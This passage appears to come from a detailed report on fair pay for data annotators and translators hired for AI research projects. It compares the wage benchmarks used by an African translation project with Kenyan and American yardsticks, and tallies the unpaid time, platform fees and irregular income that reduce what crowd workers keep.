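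Stats SA publishes only medians and similar measures from the household survey, and it notes that the employer survey's averages "do not relate to the earnings of the 'average' person". Newspapers tend to ignore this warning. BusinessTech's *This is the average salary in South Africa right now* (2020) reported the mean of R22,500 for late 2019 as what "the average worker" was paid.

The choice of the mean benefited the translators. With a 40-hour week and the 2024 exchange rate, the revised median of R5,200 comes to $1.64 an hour. A team offering $2 an hour could have truthfully claimed to pay more than the typical South African employee earned. By using the mean, Alhanai and colleagues set a target more than four times as high. A reader who cares about the workers should therefore object more to the label than to the amount.

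South Africa's minimum wage was R20.76 an hour from March 2020, or about $1.26 at that year's exchange rate. The mean formal wage in 2020 was about R129 an hour for a 40-hour week, more than six times the minimum. The median employee earned much closer to the minimum, about R30 an hour on the revised figures. By 2024 the minimum had risen to R27.58, or about $1.51, so a rate of $7.30 was nearly five times the minimum.

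### Is a translator an average employee?

Someone who can translate a reasoning test into Sepedi or Tsonga has skills that most employees lack, so an average across all occupations may be the wrong comparison. The international classification of occupations puts translators among the professionals, along with teachers, engineers and doctors. Stats SA gives a median of R24,000 a month for professionals in both 2020 and 2022. With a 40-hour week and the 2024 exchange rate, this is $7.57 an hour.

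The $7.30 benchmark, the mean wage in the formal sector, is therefore close to the median for South African professionals, although the team didn't choose it for that reason. In a country with more equal pay, the average wage would probably be well below what professionals earn, so using it as a benchmark for translators would set a lower standard.

The stated minimum of $8.75 is 16% above the professional median, but salaried workers are also paid for days off, and freelancers aren't. South African law gives a full-time employee about 15 working days of annual leave and 12 public holidays, so someone with a five-day week works about 233 of the 260 weekdays in a year. A freelancer therefore has to earn about $8.15 for each hour worked to match a salary of $7.30 an hour. Paid leave accounts for most of the 20% margin between $7.30 and $8.75, before counting sick pay or pensions. According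 to Stats SA, three quarters of South African employees were entitled to paid sick leave in 2020, and about half had an employer who paid into a pension.

With industry averages, a researcher could still choose a low or a high benchmark. In May 2020 the mean ranged from R12,630 a month in trade to R44,941 in electricity, gas and water. Translation belongs to business services, which Stats SA groups with finance, and the mean for that group was R24,216.

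### An old wage in a later year

The benchmark dates from 2020, and the team used it several years later. Judging by the paper's references, the translation was finished by mid-2024. Annual reports of this kind also come out late. The University of Cape Town's library announced the 2020 edition in May 2022 (UCT Libraries, 2022).

South African wages had risen by then. According to BusinessTech's *This is the average salary in South Africa at the end of 2025* (2025), mean formal pay reached R29,490 a month in the third quarter of 2025, 4.3% more than a year earlier. That implies about R28,270 a month in the third quarter of 2024, 22% more than in November 2020. At 40 hours a week and R18.3 to the dollar, the 2024 figure is $8.91 an hour.

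The benchmark of $8.91 an hour is slightly more than the translators' stated minimum of $8.75. A translator would have needed to translate 376 words an hour to earn $8.91, and the team's figure assumes 369. Wages were a little lower in the months before, when the team was probably paying people, so the translators may still have been just ahead of the average. A 45-hour week would also bring the benchmark down to $7.92. But the comfortable 20% margin in the paper depends on using a wage from 2020.

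The evaluators earned about $7.30 an hour, 18% below the up-to-date average of $8.91. Paying them the average would have added about $1,030 to a project that spent nearly $29,000 on Upwork.

The benchmark is easy to keep current because Stats SA repeats the employer survey every three months. The series continues in its *Quarterly employment statistics (QES), March 2026*. A team that hired in late 2025 could have used R29,490, or about $9.60 an hour at the exchange rate then.

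### One country's average for workers in seven

Alhanai and colleagues justify the choice of South Africa by noting that people there speak four of the eight languages (Sepedi, Sesotho, Setswana and Tsonga). Most speakers of the other four live elsewhere: Amharic speakers in Ethiopia, Bambara speakers in Mali, Igbo speakers in Nigeria and Shona speakers in Zimbabwe.

The team hired people in six countries other than South Africa. They made up 16 of the 27 people listed for the eight new languages, including everyone who worked on Amharic, Bambara, Igbo and Shona. At the published price, translation fees for these four languages came to about $7,000, half the total, but the paper doesn't compare these fees with wages where the translators lived.

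All four countries are poorer than South Africa, so $7.30 is almost certainly further above the local average wage than it is in South Africa. Minimum wages give a sense of the scale, though they are much lower than average wages. Nigeria's rose from 30,000 to 70,000 naira a month, or about $45, in July 2024. Someone paid $7.30 an hour earns that in about six hours. Mali's was 40,000 CFA francs a month, or about $66, which takes nine hours.

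A full test would compare $7.30 with the average pay of employees in each country, but those averages would be harder to interpret than South Africa's. Most workers in low-income countries have informal jobs, so an average of formal wages there may describe only a small, well-paid minority.

Changes in exchange rates can also make a benchmark that was accurate in January badly wrong by December. The naira lost about two thirds of its dollar value between June 2023 and the middle of 2024, so a team that converted a 2022 Nigerian wage survey to dollars at the old rate would get a figure about three times too high. Zimbabwe introduced a new currency in April 2024, and Ethiopia let the birr float that July, after which it quickly lost almost half its value. When currencies are this unstable, pay in dollars protects workers better than pay in local currency.

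National averages may also be a poor guide to what experienced freelancers could have earned elsewhere. Based on the paper's worker profiles, the Bambara translator in Mali had earned about $7.31 per logged hour on Upwork, and the two Igbo translators in Nigeria about $12.60 and $13.40. These figures are rough because the earnings are rounded and include fixed-price jobs, for which Upwork doesn't log hours. But they suggest that the Igbo translators were already charging foreign clients far more than Nigerian wages. For them, an offer of $8.75 an hour may have been ordinary or even low, though it looks generous next to a Nigerian salary.

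### What the yardstick gets right

Despite these faults, the average wage was better for the translators than the other common benchmark, the minimum wage, would have been. If the team had aligned its pay with the minimum wage, as Dementieva and colleagues did in Ukraine, it could have offered about $1.50 an hour in South Africa. In any country with a functioning minimum wage, the average for formal employees will be higher than the minimum, and much higher if the country is very unequal.

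Anyone can also look up the average in the Stats SA series. The weakness in the African project is that it doesn't show how it got from the source to $7.30, which it could have done in a single sentence.

Using one benchmark for everyone also means equal pay for the same work across countries. One person who validated and rated the Setswana translations lived in South Africa and another lived in Botswana. Separate national benchmarks would have given them different rates, even though they did the same work for the same client. The Bambara team, split between Mali and Senegal, would have had the same problem. Separate benchmarks would also give requesters a reason to hire in whichever country has the lowest wages.

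A single rate pays everyone the same in dollars, but $8.75 buys different amounts in Johannesburg and Bamako. The rate also depends on which country's average wage is used. Mali's would have been just as public and uniform, but it would have cut everyone's pay. South Africa's was a good choice for the workers because South Africa was the richest of the project's main countries. A team that takes this approach should say that it is choosing the highest relevant benchmark, so that later projects don't treat "the average wage in one of the countries" as an equally good rule.

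Mean formal earnings in South Africa were about R28,270 a month in the third quarter of 2024, or $8.91 an hour for a 40-hour week at 18.3 rand to the dollar. If the African project's paper had included this calculation, readers could have checked the project's claim, and the team would probably have noticed that its minimum rate was 16 cents too low.

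## What other yardsticks are there, and what would each pay?

Instead of a national average, a requester can judge pay by the worker's legal minimum wage, a living wage, local pay for the same occupation or the platform's going rate. The requester can also start from wages in its own country, either converted at the market exchange rate or adjusted for prices where the worker lives. For an annotator or translator in Nairobi working for an American research team in late 2026, these yardsticks range from 71 cents to almost $29 an hour.

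The conversions here use 130 Kenyan shillings (KSh) to the dollar, rounded from the rate Koch and colleagues used to convert their Kenyan annotators' pay. A full-time month is 195 hours, or 45 hours a week times 4.333 weeks. The general limit in Kenya is 52 hours a week, but 45 is usual, according to WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage* (2026).

### The legal minimum in Nairobi

The Kenya Gazette's *The Regulation of Wages (General) (Amendment) Order, 2026* (2026) sets minimum wages for 15 groups of occupations in three kinds of place. A general labourer in Nairobi must get at least KSh 18,047.40 a month on a monthly contract, or KSh 161.34 an hour if hired by the hour. Over 195 hours, the monthly wage works out to about KSh 93 an hour. The hourly rate is probably higher because people hired by the hour can't count on a full month's work. Freelancers can't either, so the hourly rate is the fairer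 comparison for them.

The schedule has no row for translators or annotators, so a requester has to pick the closest job, and the choice changes the rate. A copy typist gets KSh 219.28 an hour and a general clerk KSh 250.38. When Fairwork (2021) rated Kenyan platforms, it found no obvious category for most gig workers and used "car driver". Outside the cities and larger towns, the labourer's hourly minimum falls to KSh 90.17, though an online translator there does the same work for the same client. The rates also leave out the housing allowance, normally 15% of basic pay, that employers owe workers they don't house. The schedule's figures are worth checking for misprints before copying, since it lists an hourly rate of KSh 1,754.68 for waiters and cooks in Nairobi, almost certainly because of a misplaced decimal point.

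Kenya updates its minimum wage rates, but Uganda set its minimum at 6,000 shillings a month in 1984 and still had that rate four decades later, when it was worth less than $2. Ethiopia had no general minimum for private employers when the African translation project hired its Amharic translator there. A promise to pay "above the local minimum wage" therefore guarantees workers nothing in Ethiopia and almost nothing in Uganda.

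The minimum wage is most useful for identifying unacceptably low pay. It is public and backed by law, so a team that pays less than the minimum for a comparable local job has no good excuse. Fairwork (2023) applies a stricter test by deducting work-related costs from pay before comparing it with the minimum. Of the 12 Kenyan platforms it rated that year, only the delivery company Glovo could show that all its workers passed this test. Critics object that the minimum can be far too little to live on.

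### What a family needs

The Anker method, named after Richard and Martha Anker, is one of the most widely used ways to estimate a living wage. Researchers add up what a decent life costs a family, then calculate how much one earner must be paid to cover it.

The researchers first design a cheap diet that meets nutritional standards and suits local tastes, and price it where workers shop. Then they add rent and utilities for a modest but sound home. Pricing every other need separately would take too long, so they use household surveys to see how much families spend on everything else relative to food. Poor families may spend little on doctors or school because they can't afford more, so the researchers check those amounts separately and raise them if necessary. They usually add about 5% for emergencies.

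The remaining steps turn the family's costs into a wage. The Global Living Wage Coalition's *Living Wage for Lake Naivasha, Kenya* has the 2025 figures for a flower-growing area northwest of Nairobi:

- A family of five needs KSh 56,762 a month, or about KSh 373 ($2.87) a day for each person.
- The family has 1.69 full-time earners, so each must take home KSh 33,587.
- Income tax and payroll deductions add KSh 7,068, which brings gross pay to KSh 40,655 a month.
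- Over 195 hours, that is KSh 208 an hour, or $1.60.

The labourer's monthly minimum in Nairobi is 44% of that gross wage.

The method assumes a second adult who works about two thirds of full time. This is reasonable for an average, but it makes the wage too low for a sole earner. A single parent with the same household would need to take home the whole KSh 56,762, or KSh 291 an hour before tax.

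Nairobi is also probably more expensive than Naivasha. The coalition did its Kenyan studies in areas with export farms because the farms' buyers and certifiers wanted them. Global Living Wage Coalition's *Living Wage for Rural Kericho, Kenya*, which covers a tea-growing area, gives a 2025 figure of only KSh 34,604 a month, and Nairobi is probably more expensive than Kericho too. A one-bedroom flat in Nairobi costs KSh 15,000 to 25,000 a month, according to The Standard's *How workers are coping with widening wage costs gap*. If housing cost a Nairobi family KSh 10,000 a month more than a Naivasha family, the living wage would rise by about KSh 30 an hour before tax.

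The Naivasha figure also rests on older data than its date suggests. The Ankers did the original study in March 2014, when the gross living wage was KSh 18,542. The coalition has since updated it with Kenya's consumer price index, which follows 234 goods and services in Nairobi and 13 other towns (Global Living Wage Coalition, 2023). This captures inflation but not changes in how families live or in local rents. The tax step also needed updating, since deductions rose from about 7% of the gross wage in 2014 to 17% in 2025.

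The Global Living Wage Coalition (2020) offers estimates, called reference values, for places without a full study. They come from a regression on 40 full studies that predicts what a study would probably find. Reference values are quick to use, but they are not based on food and rent prices collected locally.

### WageIndicator's higher estimate

WageIndicator, the foundation that proposed the living tariff, surveys prices itself, online and in person, in many countries. Its basket is similar and covers food, housing, transport, water, phone, clothing, health and education, plus 5% for unexpected expenses. It bases family size on national birth rates. For its typical family, WageIndicator assumes that one adult works full time and estimates the other's working hours from national employment figures. It publishes a separate estimate for families with one earner.

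WageIndicator's *Living Tariff Tool* put the gross living wage for one Kenyan region at KSh 51,868.35 a month in February 2024. WageIndicator's *Living Wages in the Gig Economy* (2024) converts monthly wages to hourly rates by dividing by 4.333 weeks and 45 hours. The result is KSh 266, or $2.05 at the 2026 exchange rate. That is 28% above the 2025 Naivasha figure, although the estimate is older. An earlier WageIndicator estimate for the Kenyan coast was KSh 54,000 a month, according to a summary of the method published by the Dutch sustainable-trade organisation IDH (2021).

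Different regions and definitions account for some of the gap. WageIndicator's gross figure, for example, includes the employer's share of social security. Housing may matter too, since the tool prices a three-bedroom flat. A current figure would probably be higher still, because in November 2025 WageIndicator added unemployment and part-time work to its formula for the number of earners (Guzi, Amanquarnor and colleagues, 2026, *Living Wages, Living Income, Living Tariff Worldwide*). Both reduce the number of earners in a typical family, so each one has to earn more.

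Two careful methods give estimates that differ by a quarter or more, which is a good reason not to quote a living wage to the nearest shilling. Supporters answer that even the lower estimate is based on what people need, not on what the local labour market makes them accept. Companies such as Unilever and IKEA use the figures to check what they pay their own employees, according to WageIndicator's *Towards a Living Tariff*.

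Those are employees' wages, however, and a freelancer needs more per paid hour. WageIndicator's *Living Tariff* tool, developed with the German development agency GIZ, adds the cost of equipment and the taxes and social security that self-employed people pay themselves. It allows for unpaid working time by dividing the monthly amount by fewer hours. Suppose a Nairobi translator works 45 hours a week, nine of them on bids, messages and training, and spends KSh 5,000 a month on a laptop, internet and electricity. The translator then needs to earn KSh 56,868 a month from 156 paid hours, which is KSh 365 an hour ($2.80), or 37% more than the employee's living wage. This simplified calculation doesn't recalculate tax.

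The tool covers translators, but it doesn't account for skill or experience, so a beginner and a veteran get the same tariff. It also assumes steady work all year, which few freelancers have. It therefore makes more sense as a minimum rate for skilled work than as a price.

### What skilled work earns in Kenya

A team that needs a translator could base the pay on what Kenyan translators normally earn. The Bangladeshi project followed this principle when it compared physicians' earnings with a government doctor's starting salary. Defenders of this approach like it because workers don't lose income by taking the research job, and nobody has to argue about what counts as a decent life.

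Kenya has no official pay scale for translators like the one for government doctors. For annotators, the nearest published figure may be for data-entry specialists. Payscale's *Average Data Entry Specialist Hourly Pay in Kenya* (2026) gives a median of KSh 200 an hour ($1.54), with the middle half earning KSh 103 to 450. Payscale is a commercial site, and its median is below the legal hourly minimum for a general clerk in Nairobi, so the figure deserves little weight.

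Teachers are a better comparison for translators, since they are usually graduates and work with language. About 1.5 million Kenyans earned KSh 50,000 to 99,999 a month in 2025, and the largest group, 338,531 people, worked in education, according to allAfrica's *Majority of Kenyans Earn Between Sh50,000 and Sh99,999 Monthly* (2026). The headline is wrong, because this is the largest pay band, not a majority. At 195 hours a month, the band is KSh 256 to 513 an hour, or $1.97 to $3.94. The data clearly cover only formal jobs, since they include fewer than 12,000 people earning under KSh 10,000 a month.

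*Appendix A (Estimating Translation Costs)* of the Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines, a guide for researchers who run surveys in several countries, recommends asking local or regional networks for the usual rates. That is good advice for Swahili, which has a working translation market, but in a language with two or three professional translators, the usual rate is whatever those people charge.

### The going rate on the platform

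Upwork advises clients that translators typically cost $15 to $25 an hour, which is KSh 1,950 to 3,250. It lists prices of $0.08 to $0.15 a word for common languages and $0.25 to $0.50 a word for specialised work such as legal texts. The African translation project paid $0.0237 a word, less than a third of Upwork's lowest listed price.

These are asking prices on a page that advertises the platform, not a record of what Kenyans earn there. The African translation project's Bambara and Igbo translators had earned only about $7 to $13 an hour on Upwork, judging by their profiles. Upwork itself suggests hiring in countries with lower living costs to save money.

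Even so, the list is useful for checking assumptions about speed. A translator who earns the same at $15 an hour as at $0.08 a word translates about 188 words an hour. At the top of the two ranges, $25 and $0.15, the pace is 167. The African project's rate of $8.75 an hour was based on an assumed 369 words an hour. At 188 words an hour, its price per word would have paid $4.46 an hour. Upwork's hourly and per-word prices may describe different people, so this comparison suggests that the project's assumed speed was too high but doesn't establish it.

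Requesters need to know the going rate to budget, because an offer far below it may attract no experienced workers. Defenders of market rates add that the worker has agreed to the price. Critics reply that platforms let clients choose among workers in dozens of countries, so the going rate partly reflects how badly the poorest bidders need the work. The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines note, however, that translators in rare language pairs may expect higher pay, which should help speakers of Tsonga or Bambara if they know how few competitors they have.

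### The minimum wage where the requester lives

An American team might pay everyone at least the legal minimum for an employee at home. The federal minimum has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, which is KSh 943. That is nearly six times the minimum hourly wage for a labourer in Nairobi, and five cents below the $7.30 benchmark that the African translation project based on South African wages.

This yardstick needs no data about the worker's country, so it suits a job open to people anywhere, where the requester may not know who will take it. Supporters also see it as a matter of consistency, since the requester's own society has decided that work shouldn't pay less than this.

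If requesters pay their own local minimum wage, the amount depends on where they are located, regardless of the worker's circumstances or skill. Washington State, where the Gates Foundation is based, has a minimum of $17.13 an hour, more than twice the federal one. A Kenyan university could hire the same translator for $1.24 an hour under the same rule. Critics also worry that a team with a fixed budget will hire fewer people at the higher rate.

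For translation, the professional wage is a better American comparison than the minimum wage. The median interpreter or translator in the United States earned $28.93 an hour in 2025, and the lowest-paid tenth earned $17.82 or less, according to *National Wages 27-3091.00* on O*NET OnLine, a US government-sponsored site about occupations. An American team that pays a translator abroad the American minimum of $7.25 is paying a quarter of that median.

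### Adjusting an American wage for Kenyan prices

To convert a rich-country wage by PPP, a team scales it by the difference in prices:

PPP-adjusted wage = rich-country wage × (local prices ÷ rich-country prices).

Salary Converter's *Is Nairobi Expensive?* puts Nairobi's prices at 24.7% of New York's. Adjusted for that difference, the median American translator's hourly wage of $28.93 becomes $7.15, or KSh 929, compared with KSh 3,761 at the market exchange rate. The US federal minimum wage of $7.25 becomes $1.79, or KSh 233, which is below the legal minimum for a clerk hired by the hour in Nairobi.

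The results differ by a factor of four because the market exchange rate mostly reflects things that cross borders, such as tea, oil, machinery and loans. It doesn't equalise the prices of haircuts, bus rides or rooms, which depend on local wages and land and are cheap in Nairobi largely because the people who provide them earn little. A dollar converted into shillings therefore buys more there than in New York.

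A team should use the exchange rate to find out what the work would cost at home, and PPP to judge how well the pay would let someone live in Nairobi. Suppose it pays the translator $7.15 an hour as the PPP equivalent of $28.93. If the price index is right, the translator can live about as well as an American colleague, and the team saves $21.78 an hour. Defenders of PPP emphasize the equal standard of living, while critics emphasize the saving.

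Critics also make the practical objection that PPP overstates what pay is worth to anyone who spends much of it on laptops, phones, software or a child's study abroad, which cost people in Nairobi about as much as people in New York, or more. Adjusting pay for PPP also rewards the requester for the low local wages that make Nairobi cheap in the first place.

The adjusted figures also depend on the price index. Salary Converter is only a rough guide. It lists a one-bedroom flat in Nairobi at $500 a month, while The Standard's range comes to $115 to $192, so Salary Converter's basket may reflect the spending of foreigners and the rich. It also compares Nairobi with New York, one of the most expensive cities in America. Official comparisons of whole countries have put Kenyan prices at roughly a third of American ones in recent years, which would raise the translator's $7.15 to about $9.60 and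 the adjusted minimum to about $2.40. A research team should use the World Bank's PPP factor for private consumption and state the year.

### From 71 cents to $29

The table lists these figures in order for one worker in Nairobi, along with the Kenyan pay from GENDIS, Koch and colleagues' dataset of YouTube comments. The GENDIS rates are based on an assumed eight-hour day.

| Yardstick or actual pay | Starting figure | KSh an hour | Dollars an hour |
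|---|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum, labourer on a monthly contract | KSh 18,047.40 a month | 93 | $0.71 |
| Legal minimum, labourer hired by the hour | KSh 161.34 an hour | 161 | $1.24 |
| GENDIS, lower Kenyan rate | KSh 1,360 a day | 170 | $1.31 |
| Data-entry specialists, median | KSh 200 an hour | 200 | $1.54 |
| Anker living wage, Lake Naivasha, 2025 | KSh 40,655 a month | 208 | $1.60 |
| GENDIS, higher Kenyan rate | KSh 1,808 a day | 226 | $1.74 |
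| US federal minimum, PPP-adjusted | $7.25 × 0.247 | 233 | $1.79 |
| Legal minimum, clerk hired by the hour | KSh 250.38 an hour | 250 | $1.93 |
| Largest formal pay band, 2025 | KSh 50,000 to 99,999 a month | 256 to 513 | $1.97 to $3.94 |
| WageIndicator living wage, February 2024 | KSh 51,868.35 a month | 266 | $2.05 |
| Living tariff, invented example | KSh 56,868 for 156 paid hours | 365 | $2.80 |
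| Median US translator, PPP-adjusted | $28.93 × 0.247 | 929 | $7.15 |
| US federal minimum | $7.25 an hour | 943 | $7.25 |
| Upwork's range for translators | $15 to $25 an hour | 1,950 to 3,250 | $15 to $25 |
| Median US translator | $28.93 an hour | 3,761 | $28.93 |

No yardstick falls between $4 and $7. All the Kenyan figures and the PPP-adjusted American minimum wage are below that gap, and the rest are above it. Whether a team starts from Kenyan or American wages therefore matters much more than which Kenyan yardstick it picks.

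GENDIS is near the bottom. Its lower rate is 5% above the labourer's hourly minimum, and both its rates are below the clerk's. The hourly comparison is slightly harsh, because Koch and colleagues paid by the day, and even the lower rate just exceeds the clerk's daily minimum of KSh 1,336. Adding the 15% housing allowance raises that minimum to KSh 1,537, which only the higher rate meets. The Anker living wage lies between the two rates, and WageIndicator's is above both. If the team labelled the comments before the minimum rose by 12% in May 2026, the rates compare slightly better with the legal minimums.

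The three Kenyan annotators all had degrees, in fields such as engineering and law, so formal graduate pay is probably the most relevant comparison, and both rates are below it. Even adjusted for purchasing power, KSh 170 to 226 an hour is worth $5.29 to $7.04 in New York prices, which is below the American federal minimum wage. The whole job took 10 to 12 hours, so each annotator earned roughly KSh 1,700 to 2,700. A living wage is still relevant to such a short job, because people who live off freelance work fill their months with short jobs, and if every client considered it irrelevant, none of them would pay it.

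The speech project that paid translators 8 cents a sentence, about KSh 10.40, stated that this was above the minimum wage. By the Kenyan figures, a translator in Nairobi would need to finish 16 sentences an hour to earn more than the labourer's hourly minimum, and 25 to earn more than the clerk's. Both rates seem possible with short sentences, but 25 an hour leaves less than two and a half minutes for each.

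Exchange rates can make the two halves of the table diverge. Between 2014 and 2025 the Naivasha living wage rose by 119% in shillings but only 46% in dollars, because the shilling fell against the dollar. A team should recheck its pay against local prices at least once a year if it sets pay in dollars, and more often if it sets pay in shillings.

### Setting a price for the Nairobi translator

These yardsticks work best together. A team hiring in Nairobi could take the living tariff of KSh 365 an hour as its floor and the top of the formal pay band, KSh 513, as a rough professional rate, then time a few translators on a sample of the text. At 250 words an hour, the floor comes to 1.1 cents a word and the professional rate to 1.6 cents. The African translation project's rate of 2.37 cents a word would pay $5.93 an hour at that speed, well above both. The team would need to pay 2.9 cents a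 word to match the American minimum wage and 6 cents to match the bottom of Upwork's hourly range.

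## How much do workers keep once unpaid time and fees are counted?

The African project's figure of $8.75 an hour leaves out unpaid time and fees. Researchers have found that unpaid time makes up roughly a quarter to a third of all working time on microtask platforms. Translators seem to lose less. Still, a translator on the African project who made $8.75 per hour of translating would have kept about $7.01 per hour of work, assuming the share of unpaid time that translators and transcribers reported in 2022 and the 10% fee that Upwork charged in 2024. That is less than the $7.30 benchmark the project was meant to beat.

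### Hours that nobody pays for

Before any paid work starts, a worker has to find the job, read the description, apply or pass a test, and sometimes ask the requester what the instructions mean. Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021), in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, timed these activities with a browser extension that 100 Mechanical Turk workers used for a week while they completed 40,903 tasks. The extension recorded which page was open and whether the worker was scrolling, typing or moving the mouse. It counted time on a task as paid unless the task expired before the worker could finish. It counted searching, watching particular requesters for new work, previewing tasks, sending messages and checking payments as unpaid.

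The median worker spent 67 minutes a day on tasks and another 33 minutes on unpaid work. The median wage was $3.76 an hour counting only time on tasks and $2.83 counting the unpaid time too. The wage drops by about a quarter, although a third of the time was unpaid, because each median comes from a different ranking, with a different worker in the middle. Multiplying one median by another therefore may not give an exact answer.

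The real loss was probably larger. Toxtli and colleagues left out the time between accepting a task and first interacting with it, when people read the instructions, because researchers disagree about whether that is paid work. Their extension also didn't record anything workers did away from the site, such as asking on a forum whether a requester pays.

The 45 participants in India spent 45% of their working day on unpaid activities, compared with 23% for the 41 in the United States. The workers in India spent only slightly longer on these activities (35 minutes a day against 27, a gap that could be due to chance) but did less than half as much paid work. Workers who had done tasks reserved for holders of Amazon's "Masters" qualification spent 20% of their time on unpaid activities, compared with 43% for the others.

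An older and much larger dataset suggests a different main cause. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, analysed 3.8 million tasks that 2,676 workers logged between September 2014 and January 2017, also through a browser extension. The biggest loss came from tasks that workers started and then gave up, which earned them nothing and took 45,778 of 143,981 hours (32%). Gaps between tasks took only about 4,600 hours, but Hara and colleagues counted only gaps shorter than a minute, so longer searches are missing.

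The 45,778 hours may be too high. The median abandoned task lasted 28 seconds and the mean more than six minutes, so a small number of very long tasks make up most of the total. This extension, unlike the later one, did not check for mouse or keyboard activity, so the total probably includes time when a task was open in a browser tab while the worker did something else. If every abandoned task had lasted 28 seconds, the total would have been about 3,500 hours.

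In the ILO's 2018 survey of 3,500 microtask workers in 75 countries, respondents reported about 20 unpaid minutes for each paid hour, or a quarter of their working time. Average pay was $4.43 per paid hour and $3.31 per hour when unpaid time was included.

Translators get longer jobs, so they probably need to search for work less often. Fairwork (2022) surveyed 213 translators and 188 transcribers in 88 countries who worked through nine specialist platforms. On average, they reported spending 11% of their working time on unpaid activities, mostly looking or applying for jobs. The share was 3% on Translated, the agency that handled the African project's medical questions, and almost 20% on Rev, an American transcription and subtitling platform.

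Translated's software matches each job with a translator and sends an offer by email, while Rev puts jobs on a list and whoever clicks first gets them. A former subtitler in Spain told Fairwork that she kept Rev's page open for around 14 hours a day and spent about 60% of her working time looking for jobs. On Upwork, translators write proposals and compete for each contract. Fairwork did not include Upwork in the translation survey, so 11% is only a rough guess for translators there.

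Some platforms now pay for part of this time. According to Fairwork's 2025 ratings, Prolific pays people for screening questionnaires, and each Remotasks payment includes an amount for loading and reading the task. Requesters on any platform can also pay for unpaid time themselves, for example by paying for training, which Dementieva and colleagues left unpaid in their Ukrainian news project.

### Finished work that earns less than the stated price

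Workers can also finish the paid part of a job and not receive full pay, and the best-known reason is rejection. Hara and colleagues knew the outcome of about 30% of the tasks in their data, and requesters had rejected only 0.6% of those. The rejection rate may be low partly because many requesters accepted only workers with high approval rates, which gave workers a good reason to abandon a half-finished task they were unsure about. In Dementieva's project, by contrast, about 40% of the paid tasks seem to have earned only the lower pay rate for rejected work.

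Rejections are only one kind of non-payment. Of the 776 workers in 100 countries whom Fairwork surveyed for its 2025 ratings, 31.2% had at some point not received payment, and 38% had experienced late payment. The 31.2% is consistent with the 0.6% because someone who has done thousands of tasks needs to lose only one payment to be included in it.

Translators can also lose pay when the requester or agency uses translation software. On Translated, a translator sets a price per word but receives as little as 30% of it for passages that the software has found in its database of earlier translations. In Fairwork's 2022 survey, a translator in France objected that checking those passages takes time too, and described being paid for 1,000 words while reading 2,000. A translator in Malta reported a compulsory 15% cut for machine suggestions that the translator normally deleted. Other translators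 may earn more, because good suggestions let them finish more words an hour. A discount lowers the hourly wage if the suggestions save too little time to make up for it, and the agency sets the discount before anyone knows how much time they will save.

Transcription rates are easy to misread because platforms pay per hour of audio, not per hour of work. Fairwork estimates that an hour of audio takes three to six hours to transcribe, so TranscribeMe's basic rate of $15 comes to $2.50 to $5 per hour of work. The Kenyan speech project's $38 an hour for transcribers would likewise be roughly $6 to $13 if it meant an hour of audio.

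### Fees and the cost of getting paid

When the African project hired its translators in 2024, Upwork charged a flat 10% fee, which reduced their pay from $8.75 to $7.88. At today's maximum fee of 15%, they would keep $7.44, so the fee alone would use up nearly all of the project's 20% margin over the average wage.

Upwork also charges freelancers to apply for jobs, through tokens called Connects that cost 15 cents each in 2025. Someone who spends ten Connects on each of ten proposals and wins one job has paid $15 for it. On a $350 job, that is about 4% of the price, on top of Upwork's fee.

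A Kenyan freelancer told Fairwork that Fiverr took a 20% commission and released the money 14 days after a job was finished. Fiverr offers faster payment for an extra fee. Not every platform deducts a commission from the worker's pay. Mechanical Turk charged its commission to requesters, and Translated lets translators invoice their own rate. A requester therefore has to check who pays the fee before comparing rates across platforms.

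After the platform takes its share, bank fees, payment company fees and currency exchange can further reduce what workers keep. Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) studied these deductions in *Data Work in Egypt*. They surveyed Egyptians who worked on Microworkers and Clickworker in 2024, receiving 639 complete and 308 partial questionnaires, and held small group discussions about pay with 11 data workers.

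One participant worked for UHRS, Microsoft's microtask system, through Clickworker. Clickworker held the money for 39 days before sending it to PayPal, and the worker then had to wait until the start of the next month to move it to a card. Egyptian banks had refused to deal with PayPal, so the worker bought a card from the post office for 120 Egyptian pounds (EGP), plus about EGP 15 every three months. Together, these fees came to $2.84, which is small next to the average platform income of $58.76 a month. But Raymond and colleagues found that many people had earned less than $10 in three months, and the card would cost them more than a quarter of that income.

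Such fixed charges are hardest on people who earn little from each platform. In the survey, 120 respondents had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get their money into Egypt. Raymond and colleagues don't report what the intermediaries charged.

Workers also pay for their computer, electricity and internet connection. These costs are hard to assign to one job, because a person who owns a laptop would probably need it anyway. Employees have work expenses too, such as bus fares, so a fair comparison would not deduct costs only from the freelancer's pay.

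### Gaps between jobs

A good hourly rate does not produce a good monthly income if the work runs out. Alejandra (a pseudonym), a data worker in Peru described in Fairwork's 2025 ratings, aimed to earn $10 to $15 a day by working six to nine hours on the Appen platform. On some days she earned only $1 to $3. She received alerts for tasks that were gone by the time she opened the site, and the tasks that did appear often came in the evening, after she had waited all day.

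The Egyptian survey found the same irregularity on a larger scale. Raymond and colleagues measured how much each person's platform earnings varied over three months by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. The largest group had a value above 100%, which generally means one month of income and little or nothing in the other two.

The Egyptian data workers surveyed by Raymond and colleagues earned well above the minimum wage per hour, although the paper concludes that they earn less than half the minimum. It compares their average platform income of $58.76 a month with a minimum of EGP 7,000 ($147), which is for a full-time month, but they spent an average of 12.3 hours a week on the platforms. Over 195 hours, the minimum comes to about 75 cents an hour. Raymond and colleagues put average hourly pay at $1.22, and their figures for monthly income and weekly hours imply about $1.10. The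 gap was wider at the time of the survey, because the minimum was EGP 6,000 until March 2025.

So the typical respondent earned at least the legal minimum per hour but had too few hours. Some didn't want more hours, since nearly half had another job. But 83% gave financial need as their main reason for doing data work, and three quarters depended on it to pay their bills.

### What an hour earns in the end

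Hara and colleagues provide the clearest data on microtask earnings, although the data are old. When they added up the time from accepting each task to submitting or abandoning it, the median worker earned $1.77 an hour. That method counts the same minutes twice when someone accepts several tasks at once, and correcting for this raised the median to $2.11. Including the short gaps between tasks lowered it to $1.99. By the first method, only 4% of workers earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

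In the same data, the average requester paid $11.58 an hour for completed tasks and the median requester paid $4.57. However, a few low-paying requesters posted most of the work, including one that posted over 400,000 tasks. A research team could therefore pay more than most other requesters and still meet workers who usually earned about $2 an hour. These workers could also see how low the pay was, because the extension that collected the data was designed to show them each task's hourly rate.

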